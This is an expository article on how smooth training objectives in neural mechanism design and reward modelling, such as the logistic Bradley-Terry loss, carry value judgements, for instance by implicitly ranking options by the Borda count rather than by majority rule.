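# Smooth training objectives in neural mechanism design and the value judgements they carry

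## Learned mechanisms and the objectives they are trained on

Neural mechanism design uses neural networks to find rules for collective decisions, such as who wins an auction and at what price, how a group shares a common fund, or which option an electorate chooses. Economists call such a rule a mechanism. It takes people's reports (bids, votes, rankings) and returns one outcome for all of them. Researchers also call the field differentiable economics or, for voting, differentiable social choice. The methods depend on a training objective, a single number that a computer can improve in small steps. An objective that is easy to optimize this way often differs from the standard the designer would defend in public, and the difference can change who wins.

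### From derived rules to learned ones

The details of a mechanism matter because people respond to them. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, give the example of two buyers who each submit a sealed bid for an asset. If the highest bidder wins and pays a price set in advance, buyers do best to exaggerate. If the winner pays her own bid, buyers bid less than the asset is worth to them. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, a rational buyer can do no better than bid her true value. Economists call this last property incentive compatibility, which means that no participant can gain by misreporting.

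Classical design starts from axioms, which are properties that a collective rule must have in every case, such as treating all voters alike. The theorist then looks for a formula that provably has them. Roger Myerson found the revenue-maximising auction for a single item in 1981. Progress beyond one item has been slow, and Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) noted in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* that theorists still had no complete solution for two bidders and two items.

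Dütting's group replaced the formula with two neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. One network takes all the bids and returns the probability that each bidder receives each item. The other returns what each bidder pays. The researchers assumed that the auctioneer knows how bidders' valuations are distributed, drew samples from that distribution, and adjusted the parameters to raise average revenue while driving the possible gain from lying towards zero. The resulting auctions closely matched the optimal ones wherever those are known from theory, and the method also handled five bidders and ten items, a case with no known optimum. For two bidders and three items, with values rounded to five levels, the networks took just over nine hours, compared with 69 for an older method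 based on linear programming, and left bidders less to gain from lying.

A learned mechanism is a rule whose parameters come from training. In their February 2026 review, *Methods and Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du write that theorists started with axioms and derived a formula, whereas engineers start with objectives and constraints and get whatever rule the training finds. Axioms can still be used as features of the network's architecture, as terms in the training objective, or as criteria for auditing the rule after training.

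Dütting's group built the allocation network so that the probabilities for an item never add up to more than one, and the payment network so that no bidder pays more than her reported value for what she receives. Both properties hold for every possible input. Outside some special cases, truthfulness holds only approximately, because the group imposed it only as a constraint on the average gain from lying across the training samples.

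A neural network trained to imitate a voting rule can violate the axioms that the rule satisfies. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, trained three types of network to reproduce standard voting rules, all of which treat every voter alike and every option alike. The networks could match the rules' winners accurately and still break those two requirements.

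Tacchetti and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe how researchers have tried learned mechanisms in auctions, simulated tax systems and redistribution games with human players. The largest practical use is in language models. Developers train a reward model, a network that scores possible responses, on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Reward models are a routine part of building commercial systems, but Tacchetti and colleagues describe research on learned economic policies as "largely at a proof-of-concept stage". They report that practitioners do not consider such policies ready for deployment, especially in wealth redistribution or public health.

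### Axioms and voting rules on five ballots

Suppose five neighbours rank three uses for an empty plot, A, B and C. Three of them rank the uses in the order A, B, C, and the other two in the order B, C, A.

All five put B above C, so a rule that satisfies Pareto optimality must do the same. Pareto optimality is the axiom that if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks the preferred option higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call this a basic requirement and observe that every standard voting method satisfies it in the classical setting.

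A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A is the Condorcet winner. Pairwise majority consistency extends this idea to a whole ranking by requiring the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. B beats C by five votes to none, so that ranking is A, B, C.

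Such a ranking does not always exist. If one of A's three supporters changes her ballot to C, A, B, then A beats B by three to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that no ranking can then respect every majority, so pairwise majority consistency imposes no requirement.

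To turn ballots into a ranking, the Borda count and the Copeland rule score each option, while the Kemeny rule scores entire rankings and picks the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. The three rules give the following results on the original five ballots.

| Rule | What it counts | Count | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | For each option, how many options each voter places below it, summed over voters | A 6, B 7, C 2 | B, A, C |
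| Copeland | Head-to-head majority wins minus losses | A +2, B 0, C −2 | A, B, C |
| Kemeny | Disagreements between a ranking and the voters, over all pairs | 4 for A, B, C; 5 for B, A, C; 6 or more for the rest | A, B, C |

Borda puts B first because B is nobody's last choice, while A comes last on two ballots. There is also an ethical case for B based on maximin, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person. Suppose a neighbour's welfare is 2 if her first choice wins, 1 if her second does and 0 if her third does. The worst-off neighbour then gets 1 under B and 0 under A. A believer in majority rule will insist on A, and we can't tell from the ballots which view is right.

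### Gradient descent

Gradient descent is the standard way to set a network's parameters. The designer defines a loss, a number that should be as low as possible. For each parameter, the computer calculates a slope, which is how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The list of all the slopes is the gradient. The computer then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the slopes, and repeats. Because the method uses only the slopes at the current parameter values, the parameters do not move when those slopes are all zero.

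A toy network for the five ballots needs just three parameters, one score for each option. It chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to that option's score, so equal scores mean equal chances. The designer wants to satisfy the voters, and gives each voter 2 points if her first choice wins, 1 for her second and 0 for her third. If *p* stands for an option's probability, the expected total is

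6*p*(A) + 7*p*(B) + 2*p*(C),

and the loss is this total with a minus sign in front.

With all scores at zero, each option has a one-in-three chance and the expected total is 5. The slope of the expected total with respect to each score is the option's probability times its points minus the current expected total, or +1/3 for A, +2/3 for B and −1 for C. A step of size 0.3 moves the scores to 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. The probabilities become roughly 0.36, 0.40 and 0.24, and the expected total rises to about 5.43. Further steps push the probability of B towards one.

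The training has worked perfectly, and the network picks the Borda winner. The designer only wanted a reasonable measure of satisfaction, and nobody in the example decided to use the Borda count. If the designer actually endorses choosing the majority winner, the network now follows a different rule.

With three options, an easy remedy is to work out the majority winner by hand and reward the network for choosing it. This gets harder with more options. With ten, the Kemeny rule has 3,628,800 possible rankings to compare. And if a network ranks options by their scores, the number of majority disagreements jumps only when two options change places, so its slope with respect to the scores is zero almost everywhere.

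### The tension, and a definition that allows a test

Designers therefore tend to optimise a substitute objective (or surrogate), a formula that stands in for the criterion, which is the standard they endorse on ethical grounds. Substitutes are usually smooth, which means that they change gradually with the parameters and have a slope everywhere. An and Du identify a central tension between objectives with ethical appeal, which often lead to non-smooth or combinatorial problems (the latter require a search through a huge number of discrete arrangements), and smooth objectives, which "may bake in unintended normative biases".

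The words "often" and "may" are right, because some designers can train directly on the criterion they care about. A seller who cares only about expected revenue can train on expected revenue, and a committee that believes in the Borda count can train on the points in the example above. The difficulty arises when a substitute objective disagrees with the criterion, and "bias" needs a narrower definition before anyone can look for it.

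The substitute reverses the criterion on a pair of outcomes, *x* and *y*, if the criterion ranks *x* above *y* but the substitute gives *y* the better score. An unintended normative bias can be defined as a reversal that recurs across a class of cases that can be described in advance. On the five ballots, the criterion "choose the majority winner" ranks A above B, but the satisfaction score gives A 6 and B 7. The same reversal tends to appear wherever a narrow majority's favourite is the last choice of a sizeable minority and some compromise option is nobody's last choice.

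Under this definition, a difference in numbers is harmless as long as the order stays the same. Poor training is a separate fault, because a network that stops short of the substitute's optimum may err in any direction. A designer can check for reversals before training by computing the substitute for both members of pairs that the criterion clearly ranks. The definition is also relative to a criterion, so preferring B is a bias for someone committed to majority rule but correct for someone committed to maximin.

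Nasipuri and colleagues describe a reversal from the study of reward models that is much starker than a dispute over a compromise candidate. Everyone prefers response *a* to response *b*, but the trained model gives *b* the higher reward. Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen for a wide family of losses, including the usual one, when the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. The usual loss respects unanimity if each response can receive any reward. The reversal therefore comes from the loss together with the limits of the model, so testing the loss alone, on unrestricted outcomes, would miss it.

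### Where values enter

Choosing the training criterion involves some value judgements. In one of the redistribution games that Tacchetti and colleagues describe, the researchers recruited players on a crowdsourcing platform and trained the mechanism to win a simple majority of their votes. This required deciding whom to sample and how to combine their wishes, and majority rule can shut out people with legitimate minority views. The purpose of aggregation is also open to dispute. If people disagree because they are all imperfect judges of one fact, it makes sense to treat their disagreement as noise and estimate the fact. Ge and colleagues argue that axioms may be the better guide when people disagree because their values or priorities differ.

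Training data also reflect value judgements, even when the criterion and loss stay fixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors does not express society's preferences. How the developer processes the labels matters as much. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent systems reduce the labels for each pair of options to a majority verdict before training. In the idealised case where every option can receive its own reward, training with the standard loss ranks options by Borda count if it uses every label, and by the Copeland rule if it uses only the verdicts. On the five ballots, this data-cleaning step would move the plot from B to A.

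The choice of comparisons in the dataset can also determine whether an axiom holds, even when the loss stays the same. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, construct a case with a single voter and three responses, two of them very similar and the third far from both. The reward is a weighted sum of features, with a cap on the overall size of the weights. Both comparisons with the distant response pull the weights in nearly the same direction, and together they outweigh the comparison between the similar pair. The best-fitting reward therefore ranks that pair opposite to the only voter's preference, which violates Pareto optimality. With several voters, disagreement among them can limit the weights in much the same way without an explicit cap. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that, for rewards of this type and under further assumptions,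 Pareto optimality is restored when the comparisons point evenly in all directions and have equal length, though pairwise majority consistency can still fail. This result is for an idealised dataset.

The substitute objective attracts less attention than the criterion or the data because it looks like an engineering matter. Halpern and colleagues object to this habit in reward modelling, where training is usually described as statistical estimation, which makes reconciling conflicting judgements seem a technical detail. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) call the choice of loss "a normative design decision" and compare the standard loss, which behaves like the Borda count, with two smooth losses aimed at the Copeland and Kemeny rules. All three losses take the same pairwise comparisons as input. If each loss reproduces its corresponding rule, the five neighbours get B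 from the standard loss and A from either of the others.

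## Why ethical criteria resist gradient descent

A designer who wants to train on an ethical criterion should first find out why gradient descent works poorly on it, because the remedy depends on the reason. Some criteria are flat, some have kinks, and some require a search too large for any computer. In some cases the designer does not need a substitute for the criterion.

### Five forms of difficulty

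Criteria that count votes, wins or disagreements are flat nearly everywhere. Cleveland, de Keijzer and Polukarov (2025), in *Optimal Candidate Positioning in Multi-Issue Elections*, give an example with nine voters and three candidates on a line, where each voter supports the nearest candidate. A fourth candidate who enters at position 23 wins four votes, the same four she would win anywhere between 22 and 24. At position 10 she wins none, and moving a little to either side does not help. The slope is zero at both positions, so gradient descent would leave her where she started.

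Picking a winner can also make an objective jump where its slope is not zero. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn Auction Mechanisms via Gradient Descent* (Jeunen, Stavrogiannis and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three advertisers would pay 1.25, 1.00 and 1.50 dollars for a sale, and their ads have a 75, 90 and 50 per cent chance of producing one. The auctioneer multiplies each payment by the chance raised to an adjustable power, and the highest product wins. The winner pays the lowest amount that would still have won. With the power at 1, expected revenue is 90 cents. It rises to almost 94 cents as the power increases to about 1.22, where the second ad overtakes the first and revenue abruptly drops to 90 cents. The slope is still positive just before the drop, so it can't be used to predict it.

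The minimum of several people's welfare has a kink where the lowest values are equal. If Ann's welfare is 3 and Ben's is 5, the minimum rises one for one with Ann's welfare and does not respond to Ben's. In a population of a thousand, the gradient is zero for everyone except the worst-off person. When Ann and Ben are both at 4, the minimum has no single slope, because it falls if either loses but does not rise if only one gains.

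Strict priority means that any gain in one consideration, however small, outweighs any loss in another, however large. If safety comes strictly before comfort, an outcome with safety 2.001 and comfort 0 beats one with safety 2 and comfort 10. A weighted sum agrees only if a unit of safety counts for more than 10,000 units of comfort, and whatever the weight, a small enough gap in safety would produce the wrong ranking. When both quantities vary continuously, no other formula that gives each outcome a single score succeeds either. Every level of safety would need its own interval of scores for the different levels of comfort, and the number line cannot contain that many separate intervals. A computer may still be able to apply the criterion in two stages, by maximising safety and then choosing the most comfortable of the tied outcomes.

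An auction is incentive compatible if no bidder can gain from any possible misreport of her value. Regret measures the most a bidder could gain by misreporting, but An and Du point out that computing it requires a search over misreports inside the training loop. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10, her rival bids 6, and the winner pays her own bid. An honest bid earns her nothing, while a bid just above 6 earns her almost 4. A gradient search that starts from a bid of 5 finds no gain, because she loses at 5 and at every nearby bid. Such searches can therefore understate regret, and An and Du cite work in which a stronger search found profitable misreports in auctions that had looked truthful during training.

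Gradient descent works by small adjustments, which rankings and indivisible goods don't allow. A house goes to either Ann or Ben, and twenty such items can go to five people in about 95 trillion ways. Silva and White (2024), in *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?*, note that solving a problem of yes-or-no choices exactly means trying every combination if the problem has no special structure to exploit. Some structured problems are hard too. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2018), in *High-Multiplicity Election Problems*, list finding a Kemeny winner as NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

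### Smooth, convex and computable

These examples differ in smoothness, convexity and computability, which people often confuse. A smooth objective has a slope everywhere. In a convex problem, every local optimum is also a global one, so a method that improves in small steps cannot get stuck at an inferior solution. A criterion is computable in practice, which is what matters for training, if a computer can find the best outcome in a reasonable time.

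Maximin over divisible goods is often easy to compute despite its kinks. Suppose a tutor has ten hours to divide between Ann, whose welfare is √*a* if she gets *a* hours, and Ben, whose welfare is 2√*b* if he gets *b*. Both functions are concave, which here means that each extra hour adds less than the one before. The designer maximises a new number *t*, which may exceed neither Ann's welfare nor Ben's. This replaces the kink with two ordinary constraints, and the problem is convex. The answer is eight hours for Ann and two for Ben, which gives each a welfare of about 2.83. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, use a constraint of the same form for a firm whose output depends on its scarcest input. Standard solvers find global solutions to convex problems quickly, as they note, so a designer with a problem like the tutor's can optimise maximin itself.

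The vote count on a line is flat but easy to maximise exactly. A voter supports the newcomer only if the newcomer is closer to her than every existing candidate is, so the positions that win her vote form an interval, and a computer can find where the most intervals overlap. With more issues, the intervals become balls in a space with one dimension per issue. For *n* voters, *d* issues and one opponent, Cleveland and colleagues give an exact method whose running time grows as *n* to the power *d* + 1. The problem is tractable for any fixed number of issues but NP-hard if that number can grow without limit.

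Maximizing a count exactly can still give the wrong answer if the count is a proxy for something else. The newcomer gets the most votes she can, four, at position 23, but she loses there because the candidate at position 2 keeps five. At position 1 she gets only three votes but comes first, because the other candidates get two each.

Smoothing removes the flat stretches but does not make the problem convex. If each voter's support fades gradually with distance instead of stopping at a boundary, the vote count becomes a curve with a peak near 1 and a higher one near 23. With moderate smoothing, a newcomer who starts at 3 and climbs the curve stops at the lower peak, near 1.

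Udell and Boyd study how to maximise a sum of sigmoids, or S-shaped curves, subject to constraints, and prove that this is NP-hard in general. They define sigmoids broadly, as functions that curve upwards until some point and downwards after it, including functions that only curve one way. Their proof uses *x*(*x* − 1), which is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and negative in between. If every *x* is kept between 0 and 1, a sum of such terms reaches zero only when every *x* is 0 or 1, so a method that could always maximise the sum could also solve a well-known NP-hard problem about whole numbers. Because *x*(*x* − 1) is U-shaped, this proof does not show that problems with only S-shaped terms are hard.

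A working draft of *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* describes the general problem as NP-hard even to approximate. Udell and Boyd's algorithm finds a solution as close to the global optimum as the user wants, but its running time can grow exponentially. It was fast on the problems they tried, including choosing positions for the candidates in the 2008 American presidential election to maximise their vote shares.

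### Devices for smoothing

The usual replacement for a step is the logistic sigmoid, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. An and colleagues use it in their smooth version of the Kemeny rule. For each comparison by a voter, the margin is the score of the option she preferred minus the score of the other. The exact rule adds 1 to the total disagreement if the margin is negative and 0 if it is positive. The smooth version adds σ(−margin/temperature). At temperature 1, a correctly ordered pair with a margin of 0.1 still adds 0.48, and one with a margin of 3 adds 0.05. Margins therefore affect the smooth total, although the exact Kemeny rule depends only on the order.

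For a minimum, designers can use a formula known as log-sum-exp. If the welfare levels are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ and the temperature is τ, the soft minimum is

−τ ln(*e*^(−*u*₁/τ) + … + *e*^(−*u*ₙ/τ)).

The soft minimum never exceeds the true minimum and falls short of it by at most τ ln *n*, where τ is the temperature and *n* is the number of people. If Ann's welfare is 3, Ben's is 5 and the temperature is 1, the soft minimum is about 2.87. Its slope is 0.88 with respect to Ann's welfare and 0.12 with respect to Ben's, so Ben now has some influence on training even though he is better off. At a temperature of 0.1, the slope with respect to Ben's welfare falls to about two billionths.

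When a penalty replaces a constraint, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a violation. Suppose nobody may fall below an income floor. One scheme produces a total income of 100 and respects the floor, while another produces 103 but leaves one person 1 below it. If the penalty is 2 per unit of shortfall, the second scheme scores 101 and wins. At 5 per unit, it scores 98 and loses. The designer has to choose how much extra income makes up for a shortfall, although the original constraint did not allow any shortfall. Learned auctions often treat regret in the same way.

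Some penalties have a purely technical purpose. An and colleagues penalize large margins in their smooth version of the Copeland rule because otherwise the loss on a pair with a clear majority would keep falling as the margin grew and would have no finite optimum.

To train a network to make a discrete choice, researchers usually have it set the probability of each option and minimise the expected loss. Silva and White explain that this doesn't move the optimum, because the expected loss is a weighted average of the losses from definite choices and so cannot be lower than the lowest of them. If several choices tie for best, random mixtures of them are also optimal. Computing the exact average over *d* yes-or-no choices takes 2 to the power *d* terms, so researchers estimate it from samples.

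The guarantee depends on applying the criterion to each outcome before averaging. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a welfare of 1 with the house and 0 without it, and the mechanism tosses a coin to decide who gets it. Each has an expected welfare of 0.5, so the minimum of the expected welfares is 0.5. But one of them always ends up without the house, so the expected minimum is 0. Averaging first therefore makes the coin toss better than giving the house to Ann outright, while taking the minimum first makes the two equal. Maximin over final outcomes does not imply that a lottery is fairer, though it may well be. Silva and White make the general point that smooth objectives can agree on every definite choice and still slope in opposite directions between those choices.

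Random outcomes can also affect incentives if the mechanism keeps them after training. Jeunen and colleagues consider an auction in which a higher bid buys a better chance of winning, while the price depends only on the runner-up's bid, as in an ordinary second-price auction. This pricing rule is no longer truthful, because bidders can improve their chances by exaggerating their bids without paying more. The researchers replace it with a rule suited to the lottery.

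### The cost of a closer approximation

Lowering the temperature brings the sigmoid closer to the step, but the training signal fades except near the boundary. In the smooth Kemeny loss, the gradient with respect to the margin has size *p*(1 − *p*)/τ, where *p* is the smoothed disagreement. The table shows one pair of options at three temperatures. The last column assumes that only this pair matters and that each step moves each score by 0.3 times its gradient, the same step size as in the earlier toy network.

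| Temperature | Smoothed disagreement, correct order, margin 1 (exact value 0) | Gradient at a margin of 1 | Gradient at a margin of 0 | Steps to correct a pair in the wrong order by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.197 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.00045 | 2.5 | about 370 |
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000004 | 5 | about 2 million |

An and colleagues describe the vanishing gradient as appropriate for a pair already in the right order, since widening the margin would not remove any disagreement. However, the gradient also vanishes for a pair in the wrong order by the same amount. It points in the right direction, but at temperature 0.05 it is too weak to be of much use.

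An and colleagues prove that the smooth loss approaches the exact count of disagreements as the temperature falls to zero, if no scores are tied. They show where the optimum lies but explicitly do not claim that a training algorithm will reach it. A network trained at a very low temperature may stay close to its starting point even though its loss is almost identical to the criterion.

The temperature matters only relative to the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the smoothed count as dividing the temperature by ten, so a network whose scores grow during training moves towards the flat region even at a fixed temperature. A reported temperature is therefore hard to interpret without the typical margins.

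Cooling affects the soft minimum differently. The slopes for all the people always add up to one, so the overall signal does not vanish, but cooling concentrates it on the worst-off person. If Ann and Ben are nearly level, a small change can shift almost all the weight from one to the other. With a fixed step size, training may then swing back and forth between them.

### Cooling in stages

There may be no single temperature that is both accurate and easy to train on. Vietri, Archambeau and colleagues ran into this problem in *Private Synthetic Data for Multitask Learning and Marginal Queries* (2022), while generating artificial datasets that protect people's privacy but preserve the answers to questions such as how many graduates earn at most $50,000. The income limit is a step, which they replace with a sigmoid. A sharp sigmoid has almost no slope far from the limit, and a gentle one misclassifies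 incomes near it. Their algorithm starts with a gentle sigmoid and trains until the gradient becomes small, then doubles the sharpness and continues from the values it has reached. A September 2026 paper on estimating the risk of rare system failures, *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, also sharpens a sigmoid gradually.

Designers hope that each solution will be a good starting point for the next, slightly harder problem. Silva and White show that this approach can fail even with a single yes-or-no choice. In one of their examples, the correct answer is 0, but whenever the smoothed choice is above 0.4, the loss falls as the choice moves towards 1. Training usually starts at 0.5, so it ends at 1 whatever the step size. Starting below 0.4 would lead to the correct answer, but the designer would have to know that answer already to choose that starting point.

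Methods that sampled definite choices did well on small problems, but cooling clearly beat them when Silva and White used it to remove connections from large neural networks. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that large networks may change the loss in a way that makes slopes at intermediate values more reliable. Results from pruning networks are also weak evidence about the ethical quality of a voting rule, where a small loss in average performance could hide a systematic reversal.

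Designers can combine cooling with other techniques. *Optimization of Discrete Parameters Using the Adaptive Gradient Method and Directed Evolution* (2024) calculates the loss with the exact step and uses the sigmoid's slope only to update the parameters, usually starting at a temperature of 1 or more. Each loss is therefore calculated for a definite choice, but the direction of each update still comes from the sigmoid.

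Jeunen and colleagues smoothed their revenue objective with a temperature and also tried adding random noise to the ranking scores during training. On held-out auctions from Amazon's private advertising data, the learned auction raised estimated revenue over a second-price auction by 1.10 per cent when trained without the noise and by 1.25 per cent when trained with it. They removed the noise for this test, so the auction was deterministic.

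The usual devices bring in considerations that were absent from the original criteria:

| Form of difficulty | Usual device | What the device adds |
|---|---|---|
| Counting wins or disagreements | Sigmoid in place of each step | Sensitivity to the size of a margin |
| A minimum | Log-sum-exp | Some weight for people who are not the worst-off |
| Strict priority | Weighted sum with a large weight on the first consideration | A finite exchange rate, so a large enough gain in the second consideration can outweigh a loss in the first |
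| "For every possible lie" | Penalty on the gains from lying that a search finds | A price at which lying becomes acceptable, and tolerance of lies that the search misses |
| Search over rankings or indivisible allocations | Probabilities in place of definite choices | Lotteries between outcomes, which the designer must decide how to value |

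## Learning from pairwise comparisons: the voting rule inside the logistic loss

The usual loss for reward models also uses the logistic sigmoid, σ. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, in which each option has a score *r* and a person prefers *a* to *b* with probability σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)). This probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 73 per cent if *a*'s score is higher by 1. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so each recorded choice of *a* over *b* adds −ln σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) to the loss.

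The procedure returns a single list of scores even when people really disagree, so it must combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it does so by Borda count, provided that the data cover all pairs equally and each option can receive any score.

### Predicted wins and actual wins

The proof is short. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of voters who prefer *a* to *b*. Averaged over voters, the loss on this pair is

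−*p*(*a*, *b*) ln σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) − *p*(*b*, *a*) ln σ(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)).

Its slope with respect to *r*(*a*) is σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) − *p*(*a*, *b*), which is the predicted share for *a* minus the actual share. Since *a* has its own free score, the slopes from all its comparisons must add up to zero at the optimum:

sum over rivals *b* of σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) = sum over rivals *b* of *p*(*a*, *b*).

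The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for *a*, and the right side is the number it actually has, averaged over voters. A voter who places *a* above four rivals gives it four wins, so the right side is the Borda count of *a* divided by the number of voters.

The last step is to show that a higher score goes with more wins. If *a* has a higher score than *b*, then *a* has a better predicted chance than *b* of beating each third option, and a better than even predicted chance of beating *b*. So *a* has more predicted wins than *b*, and therefore more actual wins and a higher Borda count.

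The loss can lack an optimum, for example when every voter puts *a* first, because raising *a*'s score always lowers the loss further. The usual remedy is a small penalty on the squares of the scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that an option's actual win rate then equals its predicted win rate plus a small multiple of its score. Both terms rise with the score, so the ranking still follows the Borda count. The penalized loss also has a single optimum and no inferior local ones, so any conflict with majority rule comes from the objective and better training will not remove it.

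### The majority winner in second place

Three of the neighbours' five ballots rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A, so A beats each rival by three votes to two. Only differences between scores matter, so we can fix A's score at 0. Minimising the logistic loss gives B a score of about 0.31 and C about −1.24, which ranks B first and A, the majority winner, second.

| Pair | Actual share of votes | Share that the fitted scores predict | Lead if this pair were the only data |
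|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 | grows without limit |

The predicted wins are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Multiplying these by five, the number of voters, gives the Borda counts of 6, 7 and 2.

The last column shows that the loss would order each pair correctly if it were fitted to that pair alone. But no single set of scores can produce all three leads, because A's lead over C has to equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C, and B's unanimous victory over C calls for a very large lead. The fitted scores are a compromise that misses the actual share by 0.18 on every pair. A does better against B than the scores predict and worse against C, and the two errors cancel in A's total. Since the optimum only requires the totals to match, it can rank A and B in the wrong order.

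This is hard to detect from the loss. The optimal fit has a loss of 1.679 per voter, and the best fit that does not put A below B has a loss of 1.694, less than one per cent higher. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same ballots, with colours in place of the neighbours' plans, and describes the Borda winner as counterintuitive before turning to rules based on lotteries.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

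The result assumes equal numbers of comparisons for all pairs. If the neighbours compare A with B exactly twice as often as they compare either with C, the fitted scores of A and B are equal. If they compare A with B more often than that, A comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise finds, in an example with a Condorcet cycle, that the fitted reward depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

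The number of people who judge each pair also matters. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training with reward models), Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why reward modelling works so well in practice if it violates majority axioms in theory, and argue that the conflict disappears under mild conditions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that the usual training respects pairwise majorities and Condorcet winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

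The equation for predicted and actual wins explains why. With one label per pair, every actual share is 0 or 1, and an option's wins are the number of rivals it has beaten. An option that has beaten all its rivals has the most wins and gets the highest score, but each win rests on a single label. Suppose a separate, randomly chosen neighbour judges each pair of plans. The chance that A wins both its comparisons is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. B always beats C, so B comes first whenever it beats A, and the chance of that is 40 per cent. In the remaining 24 per cent of cases, each option wins once and the scores are equal. The fit follows the labels, but it is still more likely to put B first than A, the option that most neighbours prefer.

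Duplicated options also distort the count. Suppose someone adds three rewordings of plan A, and the neighbours split evenly between any two versions of it. Each version gets 0.5 against each of the other three and 0.6 against each of B and C, for a total of 2.7. B gets 0.4 against each of the four versions and 1 against C, for a total of 2.6. A now beats B because more copies of it are on the list. Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if it is immune to this, and the Borda count is not.

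Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit has the same weakness even when the copies are only approximate, and they propose a reweighted loss. They weight each option by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other option in the data, and multiply the loss on each comparison by the weights of both options. Near-duplicates split the region around them, so together they count for about as much as one option did before. If the four versions of A share A's original weight equally, the weighted win rates are the same as before the duplication and B is first again. The method corrects the Borda count for duplicates but does not turn it into majority rule. The proof requires that people value similar responses similarly and that the data contain enough comparisons of every pair.

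Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, romance got the highest average reward on the original data, but art did after they added near-duplicates. With the reweighted loss, adding the near-duplicates barely changed the averages. They built the example to show the problem and do not claim to know how common it is in real datasets. The designer must also define the space of possible responses, and that decision affects the weights.

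### What the Borda count does with strong preferences

An and Du, citing the mathematician Donald Saari among others, describe the Borda count as favouring consensus options and softening sharp disagreements. They suggest it may help explain why language models often give answers that feel like "the safe average", which is usually attributed to deliberate safety training. Ge and colleagues note that when options can receive any score, the Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality and has other strong guarantees, though it lacks pairwise majority consistency.

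Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank options by people's average welfare if people's deviations from that average are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. In that case, the Borda count is a reasonable choice for a utilitarian, even where it overrules a majority.

The match fails when one option matters far more to some people than to others. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. If including this information lowers welfare by one unit for each of 80 per cent of users and raises it by ten units for each of the other 20 per cent, it raises average welfare by 1.2 units but loses the comparison by four to one. With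 only two options, the Borda count and majority rule agree, so switching to a majority-based loss would not help the poorer students.

The reason is that a comparison records which option a person prefers but not by how much. The Borda count in effect replaces each person's welfare from an option with that option's percentile in her own ranking, and then averages the percentiles. A person's top option therefore counts the same whether it would change her life or she only slightly prefers it to the others. This limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which may be good or bad. Siththaranjan et al. prove that no deterministic method can recover the order of average welfare from comparisons alone in every case, so a better loss on the same data can't make up for the missing information.

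They also tested the theory on a simulated population with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 gives everyone a welfare equal to its number. An option of 0.8 or more gives half the people twice its number and the other half nothing. Every option's average welfare therefore equals its number, so option 1 is the best on average. But its Borda score is only 0.55, the same as option 0.45's. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, not average welfare.

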